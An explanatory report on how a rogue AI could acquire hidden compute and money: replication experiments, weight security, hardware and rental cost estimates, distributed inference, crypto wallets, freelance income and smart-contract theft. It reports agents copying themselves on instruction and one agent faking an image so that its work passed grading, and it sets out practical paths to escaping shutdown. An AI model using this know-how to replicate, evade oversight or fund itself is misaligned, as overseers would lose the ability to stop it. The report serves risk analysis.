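# How a rogue AI could acquire hidden computing power, and whether it could be detected or denied

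## What would it mean for an AI to have hidden computing power?

Hidden compute means machines that run an AI system outside its developer's control, while the host, the machines' owner or the authorities do not know what is running on them. The term is used in the study of rogue AI, meaning AI systems that act outside the control of their developer and any authorised operator. An AI system needs a machine to run on, and whoever controls that machine can switch it off. To keep running after someone notices it, a rogue AI therefore needs machines that nobody knows to switch off, or more machines than anyone can reach in time.

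Compute is processing power. Engineers measure it in chips, in operations per second, or in the total number of operations a job takes. That total is counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training a large model takes an enormous number of them because it repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output is useful. Inference, which is running the finished model, takes much less compute at any one moment but continues for as long as the model is in use. A rogue AI needs compute for inference to run at all, but it needs compute for training only if it is to alter or improve itself.

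### An agent on a server

Qwen3.6-27B, for example, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the about 27 billion learned numbers that make it up. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran it at the research group Palisade on a server with one Nvidia A100. The A100 is a data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that does the arithmetic of large models, and this one had 80 GB of memory. When the server starts, the weights load from disk into that memory. A program called an inference server then takes in text, runs it through the weights and returns more text.

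The system described so far only answers questions. A harness, which is ordinary software that connects the model's text to tools, turns it into an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this software scaffolding and describes the loop it runs. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. The model writes down what to do next. The harness carries out that action, adds the result to the record so far and sends the whole record back for the next step. One agent in the paper, built on GPT-4, took more than a hundred actions this way with almost no human involvement.

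A harness is a small program that would run on an old laptop, but the weights need GPUs. This Qwen model needs one, a larger model in the same experiments needs two, and the leading closed models probably need a good deal more.

### Weights outside, or only the harness outside

The harness and the weights do not have to be on the same machine, and where the weights are affects who can stop the agent. In the 2023 experiments, the harness operated a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a larger one), while GPT-4 or Claude ran on equipment controlled by OpenAI or Anthropic and answered over the internet. Suppose such an agent copies its harness to a server that nobody knows about. It can act from there, but each further step still needs an answer from the model's provider. The provider can inspect the requests, and can stop the agent by closing the account or withdrawing the model. A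 stolen account would disguise who is sending the requests, but the provider could still cut them off. To do so, the provider has to recognise the agent's requests among those of all its other customers, which may be hard.

If an AI's weights are on the outside machine, no model provider can cut it off, so someone has to find the machine to stop it. In Air and colleagues' experiments, each copy ran its own inference and depended on nothing outside its machine once the transfer was complete.

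There are mixed cases. A harness might call an open-weight model served by a third company, which can cut it off, though the agent could perhaps move to a competitor. In the same Palisade experiments, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to break into a test server and set up a working copy there. Customers reach these models only over the internet, and a model that runs that way cannot send its own weights anywhere, so the agents installed Qwen's weights instead. The server ended up with a Qwen model, a harness and a set of instructions. Whether this counts as replication depends on whether the worry is about the goal, which carries over because it is only text, or about the stronger model's ability, which does not.

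For a closed model, the first obstacle is its own developer's security. Its weights exist only on machines that the developer or its partners control, so they have to be copied out before the model can run elsewhere. The protections Anthropic said it planned in October 2024 include no standing access to the weights, approval by more than one person, a physical authentication device, automated alerts on access, and fake weights as bait for intruders. The company has since set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those issues were present until recently, and Anthropic's chief executive thinks the number is typical of the industry.

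None of this matters for an open-weight model. In some of the successful Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the first machine. The researchers had not suggested this. "Escape" is an awkward word here, because the developer gave up control when it published the weights. A closed model is in the same position once somebody has leaked or stolen it.

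### Where the machines would come from, and who would not know

An AI could rent machines, hijack them, or run on hardware that someone has bought in secret or stolen, and "hidden" means something different in each case.

Cloud companies rent out GPU servers by the hour. Air and colleagues estimate that a single A100 costs one or two dollars an hour. The host knows that it has a customer and that someone is paying, but it may not know that the customer is a program or what the program is doing. Secrecy depends on a false or borrowed identity and on the host's lack of interest in what its customers run.

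When an AI hijacks a machine, its use of the machine is hidden from the owner. The machine could be a GPU server at a company the AI has broken into, or part of a botnet, a large number of hijacked devices under one controller. It stays where it was, the owner still pays for its electricity, and the owner could inspect it, reinstall its software or unplug it at any time.

If an AI buys hardware, it has no unwitting owner to hide from, because the AI, or more plausibly a person or company acting for it, owns the chips. It must still hide from the seller, the landlord and perhaps the electricity supplier, as well as the authorities where export controls cover the chips. If the hardware is stolen, the owner knows very soon that it is gone, and only its location and use stay secret.

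A deployment may also be hidden from the model's developer. If the weights have left a closed developer's systems unnoticed, the developer does not know that a copy exists. If only the harness is outside, the developer is serving the rogue agent's every request but has not recognised it. The developer of an open-weight model usually does not know who runs it. A deployment can also be secret from some of these parties and not from others. For example, a host may knowingly run a rogue AI for money without the police being aware of it.

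A person may well be involved at the start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that one individual releasing a capable agent without safeguards is enough for a loss of control. They point to ChaosGPT, an early agent that was instructed to cause harm but achieved nothing. Air and colleagues likewise distinguish deliberate release by humans from replication on an AI's own initiative. Evidence of the second would have to show that an AI had copied itself unasked, not just that it could if it tried or that it had done so on instruction. The Palisade agents acted on instruction. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which had reported no unasked attempts in its evaluations by December 2025.

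### The idea since 2023

The standard definition comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
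- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Under this definition, a system can count as capable of ARA even if it could never get its weights past its developer's security. Kinniment and colleagues left out escape because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after a leak or theft, when the system has access to its weights anyway and criminals can retrain it as they like. They cared about the threshold because it is hard to say what a system could do beyond it. An assessor would have to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some earning money to pay for others.

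They also tried to measure the ability, using twelve tasks they believed were easier than what the full ability would require. These included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing a small open model on a rented Amazon server and getting a student's password with a deceptive email. Human overseers checked actions that would affect the outside world before allowing them, and in rare cases blocked one and simulated its result. When a model refused, they rewrote the refusal, because they were testing ability rather than willingness. The four agents managed only the easiest tasks. All four were harness-outside agents built on GPT-4 or Claude, so none could have installed its own weights anywhere, and the small open model served as a stand-in. These results date from 2023 and are a poor guide to present systems, but the definition has lasted better. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in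 which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a threat in its own right.

Hendrycks and colleagues put the same idea in terms of national security. They note that North Korea has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. A sufficiently advanced AI, they suggest, might copy and improve on these methods, spreading copies of itself across scattered datacentres and using the proceeds to pay for larger projects. North Korea's example shows that an actor shut out of the ordinary financial system can steal on a large scale for years. It is weaker evidence that an AI could hold on to the machines it runs on, because North Korea has a territory and its hackers can work from places where no foreign police force can reach them. An AI without a state behind it would be running on equipment within somebody's jurisdiction, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate how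 long it could stay there.

### Replication in the developers' safety policies

For a short time, the leading companies' rules formally covered replication. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as the first framework of its kind from any company. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Autonomous replication was one of the capabilities that would trigger "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter tier of security and controls on use.

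In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines it as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic treated that ability as a step towards systems that might earn their own revenue and spend it on running copies of themselves in large operations that are hard to shut down. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically bring in the stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while it was still working out what the threats were. It now believed that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3.

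That claim is narrower than "replication is not dangerous", because it concerns only how much protection a fairly weak replicator warrants. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 version, made a different complaint. It argued that the old policy had been about containment, which covers both a model getting its own weights out and a thief taking them, whereas the new one was only about security. The two overlap, since security measures that stop a thief also obstruct a model. But an AI that works inside the company is more like an employee than an outside thief, and in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

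The policy has since changed again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, sets thresholds for two grades of chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research, but not for replication. Anthropic's general reason for the 2026 rewrite is that the world could be less safe if one developer held back while others pressed on, but its only stated reason for demoting replication is the one it gave in 2024. The policy still addresses part of the old concern in another form, because at the research threshold Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, who now include AI systems. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators in November 2026 that it had met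 this threshold, based on the models it expects rather than those it has observed.

OpenAI made a similar change, Air and colleagues wrote in May 2026. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent policy, moved replication from the "tracked" categories to the "research" categories, so replication no longer holds up a release.

Air and colleagues cite figures from the AI Security Institute in which measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, the same years in which the companies removed the trigger. The figures don't refute Anthropic's argument, which was about harm rather than ability, but they do mean that "at the levels we initially considered" describes weaker systems than the present ones. Even so, a trigger in these policies would have had limited reach, because it applies to what a company does with its own models. The models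 that copied their own weights from machine to machine in the Palisade tests were all open-weight, so anybody could already download them.

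## How much computing power would a rogue AI need?

The open-weight models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests ran on one or two GPUs. Whether that would be enough for a rogue AI depends on the size of its model and on whether it only has to stay running or also has to do a lot of work at once or train a better model. The first requirement is memory, because a model whose weights do not fit into its GPUs' memory runs very slowly or not at all.

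### Memory

The space a model's weights take up is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bytes each one occupies. Developers have usually trained models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Anyone who has the weights can round each parameter to 8 bits (one byte) or 4 bits (half a byte), which engineers call quantisation. Rounding to 8 bits loses very little quality, and 4 bits usually loses somewhat more.

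A 27-billion-parameter model therefore takes 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests has 122 billion parameters, so it takes 122 GB or 61 GB. Air and colleagues put the weights its copies needed at about 119 GB, close to one byte per parameter. A trillion-parameter model takes about 1,000 GB or 500 GB. In practice, developers leave some parts of a 4-bit model at higher precision, which makes it larger. The later Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which are open-weight and have about a trillion parameters, therefore occupy 550 to 600 GB.

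A running model also needs working memory. It reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of a word on average. For every token in the record so far, the inference server keeps some intermediate results so that it does not have to compute them again at each step. The amount is:

tokens in the record × layers in the model × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

For example, a model with 60 layers might store 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, or about 0.25 MB in total. This hardly matters for a short question, but an agent's record grows with every action, and a record of 100,000 tokens would take about 25 GB. Some newer designs compress the stored numbers to a quarter of that size or less.

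| Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Hardware that holds them | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 GB | one 80 GB GPU | 13.5 GB | one 24 GB gaming card |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | two 80 GB GPUs | 61 GB | one 80 GB GPU |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | two servers, each with eight 80 GB GPUs | 500–600 GB | one such server |

### Arithmetic and speed

In a dense model such as Qwen3.6-27B, every token passes through all the parameters. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is a sparse, or "mixture of experts", model. Most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and at each layer a small routing component selects only a few of them for each token. The model has 122 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for any one token. The next token may go to different experts, so all 122 billion have to stay in memory. A server could load experts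 from disk as needed, but disks are many times slower than GPU memory.

Inference takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. The sparse model therefore needs about 20 billion operations per token, and the dense model 54 billion. The sparse model needs more than four times as much memory but well under half the arithmetic. Neither memory nor arithmetic requirements measure a model's ability, and in the Palisade tests the smaller, dense model made working copies of itself more often.

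SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, gives 100,000 H100s a combined peak of 198 billion billion 8-bit operations a second (198 exaFLOP per second), or nearly two million billion per chip. At that rate, one chip could do the arithmetic for more than 36,000 tokens a second from the 27-billion-parameter model. A single agent runs far more slowly because the chip has to read all the active weights from its memory to produce each token. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second and the weights take up 27 GB, so a lone agent gets at most about 120 tokens a second and leaves the arithmetic units almost idle. When a server handles many agents together, one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them, so each extra agent takes much less of the chip's time than the first until working memory runs out.

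Memory much slower than the H100's still gives usable speeds. A user of Nvidia's developer forum estimated in *Why 273 GB/s?* that a 3,000-dollar desktop machine, with about a twelfth of the H100's memory speed, can run a model with 27 billion active 4-bit parameters at ten tokens a second. For comparison, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, generated up to 500 tokens a second for one user. It ran on a server of B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, with specially tuned software.

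### What it costs to rent

Running a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model on one A100 would cost $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month, based on the price of $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give. Running a copy of the 122-billion-parameter model on two H100s would cost $3,600 to $5,760, based on their price of $5 to $8 an hour for the pair.

The H100 figure still holds at the smaller cloud companies. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at 2.74 dollars per H100 per hour and the median advertised price was 3.53 dollars, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied price of 2.95 dollars, at which two H100s cost about 4,250 dollars a month. Prices differ far more between companies than between indexes.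 IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reported July prices from 1.38 to 12.29 dollars per H100 per hour, with Google near the top at about 11.06 dollars, or almost 16,000 dollars a month for two.

A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs a server with eight H100s. Renting that server costs about 17,000 dollars a month, at 2.95 dollars an hour for each H100. At 8 bits, the model needs two servers and costs twice as much.

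Gaming cards are much cheaper to rent than data-centre GPUs, but slower. On 3 December 2026, the *Cloud GPU Rental* live index listed an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, at 17 cents an hour, and a machine with four of them at 65 cents. At those rates, one card, which can hold the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, costs about 120 dollars a month. Four cards, which can hold the 122-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, cost about 470. These are among the cheapest offers available, and the site earns commissions on what it lists.

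The price of renting AI chips rose through 2026, although older chips normally get cheaper. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found H100 rents up 35% since January and H200 rents up 160%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes an earlier rise to demand for Claude, wider use of open-weight models and newly funded AI companies. A rogue AI that rented chips would face the same prices. But the hardware needed for a given ability has also been shrinking. On the Palisade task, a 27-billion-parameter model on a single A100 succeeded as often as GPT-5.4.

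### Splitting a model across servers

A model too large for one server can be split across several, with little loss of speed if a fast local network connects them. In the *8x DGX Spark Cluster Build Report*, a user describes running a 550-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter on eight desktop machines with 100-gigabit links. Network speed did not limit how fast the model generated text, because the machines' memory was slower. The links noticeably slowed only the initial processing of long inputs.

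Rented or hijacked servers in different places would have much slower links. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that AI safety researchers discuss rogue replication too little, and in the debate that followed a commenter estimated how a very large model would run over such links. The estimate assumes:

- a sparse model of 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits, so 10 TB of weights, with a quarter of the parameters active for each token;
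- 20 servers with eight H100s each, which have 12.8 TB of GPU memory between them;
- links that carry 1 GB a second, or 8 gigabits;
- 32,768 numbers, at one byte each, that have to pass from server to server for every token.

Each server holds a twentieth of the layers. For each token, a server runs its layers and needs to send only the result, the list of 32,768 numbers, to the next server. The list takes up about 32 KB, so a 1 GB/s link carries at most about 30,000 tokens a second. The commenter halved this to 15,000 to allow for real conditions. Adding servers does not lower this rate, because the links carry different tokens at the same time.

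The next step is to see how busy the chips are. With 2.5 trillion active parameters spread over 20 servers, each server does 250 billion operations per token:

2 × 2.5 trillion ÷ 20 = 250 billion

At 15,000 tokens a second, the eight H100s perform 3.75 million billion operations a second. SemiAnalysis puts their peak at 15.8 million billion, so they run at a little under a quarter of it, which agrees with the commenter's figure of 20 to 25%. The commenter thought a 1 GB/s link was borderline but would probably work, and warned that the numbers were hastily reconstructed from old spreadsheets.

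A slower link cuts output in proportion. At 0.1 GB/s, slightly less than a one-gigabit connection carries, the same servers would produce 1,500 tokens a second and use 2 to 2.5% of their arithmetic capacity. The rent would be the same at either speed. At 2.95 dollars per chip per hour, 160 H100s cost 472 dollars an hour, or about 340,000 dollars a month, so a million tokens would cost about 9 dollars over the faster link and 87 over the slower one. A sparser model would not ease the bottleneck, because the same 32 KB would have to cross the link for each token, and the chips would do even less computation between transfers. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would lower the rent, because they would then take up 5 TB, which fits on eight to twelve servers.

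The size of the list matters as much as the speed of the link, and 32,768 numbers is a lot compared with existing open-weight models. *Insights into DeepSeek V3*, about a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a figure of about 7,000. At that size, a 1 GB/s link could carry about 140,000 tokens a second, but only if the servers divide the model by layers. If they divide the experts between them instead, the paper's formula gives about 189 KB of data sent per token at every layer with experts, compared with 7 KB per move between servers when the model is divided by layers.

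Delay and working memory make the 20-server estimate look optimistic. Suppose each server, with its link, takes 50 milliseconds. A token then takes a second to get through all 20, and an agent cannot start its next token until the previous one is finished. Each agent therefore writes one token a second, about 45 words a minute, and 15,000 tokens a second requires 15,000 agents. After storing the weights, the servers have 2.8 TB of memory left for all these agents' records, or less than 190 MB each. At 0.25 MB per token, that holds a record of about 750 tokens. Even a design four times as compact would allow only 3,000, which is too short for most long tasks. Reading is easier, because the tokens of an existing text can follow one another through the servers without waiting, and agents read a great deal. But the servers would probably produce new text at well below the commenter's figure.

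Slow connections also delay the copying. Ten terabytes take nearly three hours to copy over a 1 GB/s link. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 119 GB, takes two minutes over the same link but more than two and a half hours over a 100 Mbit/s connection. In the Palisade tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

### One copy, a thousand workers or a successor

Running one copy of a small model costs between a hundred and a few thousand dollars a month, which the AI would have to earn or steal. A copy that is not running needs only disk space.

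Running a workforce of agents costs more, and how much more depends largely on working memory. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits leaves perhaps 60 GB free on a server with eight H100s. If the model has a compact design and each agent's 100,000-token record takes 6 GB, the server can hold ten agents in the middle of long tasks. A thousand agents would then need 100 servers, or 800 H100s, at about $1.7 million a month, and ten thousand would cost about $17 million a month. These rough figures would be lower if the servers moved the records of waiting agents into ordinary memory, and much lower with a 27-billion-parameter model.

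Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as inference, and a model learns from an enormous number of tokens. Adjusting an existing model is still cheap. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of new material takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A server with eight H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could do that in about 14 hours for about $340. A rogue AI with a single rented server could therefore retrain a small model for a particular job.

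A rogue AI would need thousands of chips to train a strong new model from scratch. SemiAnalysis estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Repeating that run on H100s, again at 40% of peak, would take about 6,300 of them for 100 days and cost about 45 million dollars in rent. Outside guesses for the largest models of 2026 start at around 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 290,000 H100s for 100 days and cost about two billion dollars. The machines would also need fast links, because in ordinary training they constantly exchange corrections to the parameters. These contain far more data than the short lists that servers pass to each other in inference.

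All of these amounts except the last are small compared with the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by their peak 8-bit speed. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most of the underlying estimates is about twice the low end. The estimates cover only dedicated AI chips, so gaming cards would add to the total.

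The 800 H100s needed for a thousand agents would be between 0.005 and 0.007% of the operating stock, and the 6,300 needed for a second GPT-4 would be about 0.05%. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy around 2% for more than three months. The stock tripled in 2025 and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026, so any fixed number of chips is a shrinking share of it. Ownership is concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The remaining 29% comes to nearly six million H100-equivalents, and some of the five companies rent out much of what they own.

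To match a leading AI company, a rogue AI would need a visible share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, in data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. In the debate under Segerie's post, one participant argued that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, but did not claim that they could get 5% of the world's GPUs. At the end of 2025, 5% of the AI chips in operation would have been 600,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Elon Musk's xAI was using.

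## How could an AI get money and hold it?

A rogue AI that rents even one small server has to pay for it every month, so it needs an income and somewhere to keep the money. A bank account is hard for a program to get because banks have to verify their customers' identities. A cryptocurrency wallet is easier because nobody has to approve it.

### Keys instead of names

An AI could hold money on a blockchain, a record of payments that many computers maintain together. Each holding is recorded at an address, a string of characters derived from a secret number called a private key. To spend the money, the holder's software signs a payment with the key, and the computers in the network check that the signature matches the address, but not who signed. Any program can generate a key in a fraction of a second, and an AI that has the key has as much control over the money as a person would.

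*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how close AI systems are to paying for their own operation. The researchers regard wallets of this kind as necessary for that, because nobody can disable one at the network level. US rules also leave room for such wallets, since the financial-crime regulator's 2013 guidance treats exchanges as money transmitters, but not people who merely hold or spend cryptocurrency.

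Holding money without a bank also makes it easier to lose. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 after the attacker slipped it a command. Mistaken payments on a blockchain can't be reversed, as they often can at a bank. The key to the money is also only data, so anyone who can read the memory of the machine where the AI runs, including the host of a rented server, can usually copy the key and take the money.

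### Where others can stop the money

On most blockchains, every payment is public. The record shows amounts and addresses but no names, so an observer who connects one address to a theft or a server bill can follow the money in both directions from there. (Whether this would lead anyone to the AI's machines is a matter for the section on monitoring.)

Identity checks usually happen at exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges also hold many customers' keys, which lets them block those customers' withdrawals. An AI that holds its own keys and pays its suppliers directly in cryptocurrency doesn't need an exchange. Qu and colleagues point to model services and cloud companies that accept such payments.

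Stablecoins would suit an AI whose bills are in dollars, because their value hardly moves against the dollar. But the companies that issue the main ones can blacklist an address and freeze or confiscate what it holds. Nobody can freeze bitcoin this way, but its price may fall sharply before the AI has to pay its bills. Marino and Juels think the controls on stablecoins have limits, since stablecoins remain popular with money launderers and exchanges differ in how well they enforce the rules. Freezing also depends on somebody having reported the address, so it is a greater danger to an AI that steals, whose victims will complain, than to one that quietly sells its work.

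Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list as a common misconception the idea that a wallet lets an AI "survive" on its own. They argue that a wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each payment, but does not make the agent harder to shut down, because whoever runs its servers can still switch them off. Automatic payment also does not require a blockchain, because programs can already make payments through ordinary financial companies.

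This is true of any single server. Qu and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that can fund itself but cannot yet copy itself. It may have plenty of money and still stop running when its host closes the account. However, the money can still be spent after the server is gone if a second copy of the key exists elsewhere. Another running copy of the AI, or a human accomplice, could then use it to buy a replacement. Without one of those, the balance stays on the blockchain unspent.

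An accomplice may also control the AI's money from the start. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. Each copy can have its own wallet, all copies can share one with the developer, or each can keep enough for its own costs and pass part of the surplus to the developer. They expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, because those give someone a reason to build the system. The copies' funding is easiest to cut off when they share a wallet, since the developer can empty it.

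### The break-even condition

For an agent to pay its own way, Qu and colleagues require that, over some period such as a month:

expected income ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + failed attempts

"Tools" means outside services the agent pays for, and "cloud" means servers and storage. Failed attempts are a separate item because the agent pays for the computing even when no one buys the result.

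An agent that runs its own 27-billion-parameter model on one rented A100 would pay $1,080 a month for inference and cloud combined, using the middle of the range in the previous section. If tools cost another $100 and transaction fees $20, the agent has to bring in $1,200 a month. Failed attempts add almost nothing to the bill because the agent has already paid for the hours, but they leave less time for work that sells. On the cheapest gaming card, at about $120 a month, the agent would need about $240 a month under the same assumptions.

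An agent that sends its requests to someone else's model needs only a very cheap server for its harness, but it pays for every token, so each failure costs money.

An agent that earns enough on average to cover its rent still needs savings to get through a bad month, because rent usually falls due before the income arrives. It also needs the first month's rent before it has earned anything. A person could give it that money, or it could steal it.

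### Paid work

The best evidence on whether AI agents could earn money honestly comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Most were jobs that professional freelancers had already done for clients. The median project had paid $200 and taken 11.5 hours; the mean was about $633 and 29 hours. The agents received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's.

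The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. That work was worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Manus therefore earned about $7 for each project it attempted, while the researchers allowed up to $30 of computing per attempt.

Scores have risen quickly since. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. By late October, Scale Labs, which runs the human judging, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. The first tests had a $30 limit, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The July agents had $50 or $150 per project, up to 24 hours, professional design software, and a second agent that criticised the work before submission.

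Dividing the spending limit by the success rate gives the most that an accepted project could have cost in computing:

| Agent | Projects passed | Spending limit per attempt | Highest cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $950 |

The true costs are lower, because the July limits were set high enough for most attempts to finish without reaching them. Even so, the median project paid only $200, and the six that Manus completed paid $287 on average. An agent that bought its inference from a model provider and took every job it was offered could well have lost money.

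The agent with its own server is in a better position. To earn $1,200 a month, it needs six accepted projects at the median fee. At a success rate of 2.5%, that takes 240 attempts, or one every three hours. At 21.25%, it takes about 28, or roughly one a day, which one GPU could probably manage. But if each attempt is an independent chance, an agent making 28 attempts a month would have fewer than six successes in about 44% of months, so it would need savings. It would probably also do worse than 21.25%, because that is the score of a leading closed model, not of one that fits on a single A100.

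The agent could improve its chances by choosing jobs it is good at. In the first tests, most successes were in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. Choosing which finished pieces to submit is harder. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with people about earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

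The index also doesn't measure whether an AI could get hired. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, and the freelancers they recruited had verified accounts and an average of 89 earlier jobs. An AI would start with no history and would collect bad reviews for most of its early work. The fees in the index are also what clients paid human freelancers. If an agent can do a job for a few dollars of computing, so can anyone else with the same model, and the price of that kind of job will fall.

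Evidence of agents earning real money is limited. Qu and colleagues cite a report of one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would earn around $870 a month, enough to rent an A100 at the cheap end of the market but less than the $1,200 above. They don't show that the income lasted, and they say there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long.

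An agent called Terminal of Truths gained much more. Somebody had put a joke cryptocurrency in its wallet, and by promoting the coin online, the agent raised the value of its holding to more than $1 million. A hidden agent would have to avoid such publicity, and such a holding is worth its quoted price only if the owner can find enough buyers. Still, the case shows that an AI can attract money from people who know it is an AI.

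### Theft

Most research on theft by AI agents concerns smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules. A mistake in the rules can let a stranger withdraw other people's money, and usually nobody can change the program afterwards.

In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, collected 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and asked AI agents to attack simulated copies. Because a model might have read about a theft in its training data, they looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' knowledge cutoffs (June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the others). Thieves robbed 34 of the contracts after March 2025, according to CyberInsider, and the models together reproduced 19 of those thefts. On the recent contracts, Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet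 4.5 and GPT-5 together took $4.6 million in simulated money.

That would pay for the A100 agent for more than three centuries. But every contract in the test had a flaw that a thief could use to steal money, and the agents only had to work out how. A real thief also has to find such contracts before anyone else does.

The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that the same project also had agents search 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws. They found two that they could exploit. GPT-5's simulated takings were $3,694, and the search cost about $3,476 in model fees, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218. That would pay to run one gaming card for less than two months and would not cover a week of the A100 agent's costs.

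So a thief under these conditions would barely have covered the cost of searching for flaws. If the search had cost half as much, though, the profit would have been almost $2,000. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5, which would help a thief, but the contracts' owners and rival thieves can use them too, and each flaw can be exploited for money only once.

EVMbench, a benchmark from 2026, tests the stages of such an attack separately. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that it uses 120 known flaws from 40 collections of contract code and tests whether an agent can find, repair and exploit them. In the exploit test, the agent attacks a private copy of the Ethereum blockchain on a machine with no internet access, and the test checks whether the balances have changed. The benchmark's creators tried 14 set-ups with 8 models and concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck,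 ahead of repairing them or constructing the attack. This fits the gap between the $4.6 million and the $218, since the agents had to find out which contracts were vulnerable only in the second case.

In all of these tests the agents attacked on instruction, and they took no real money.

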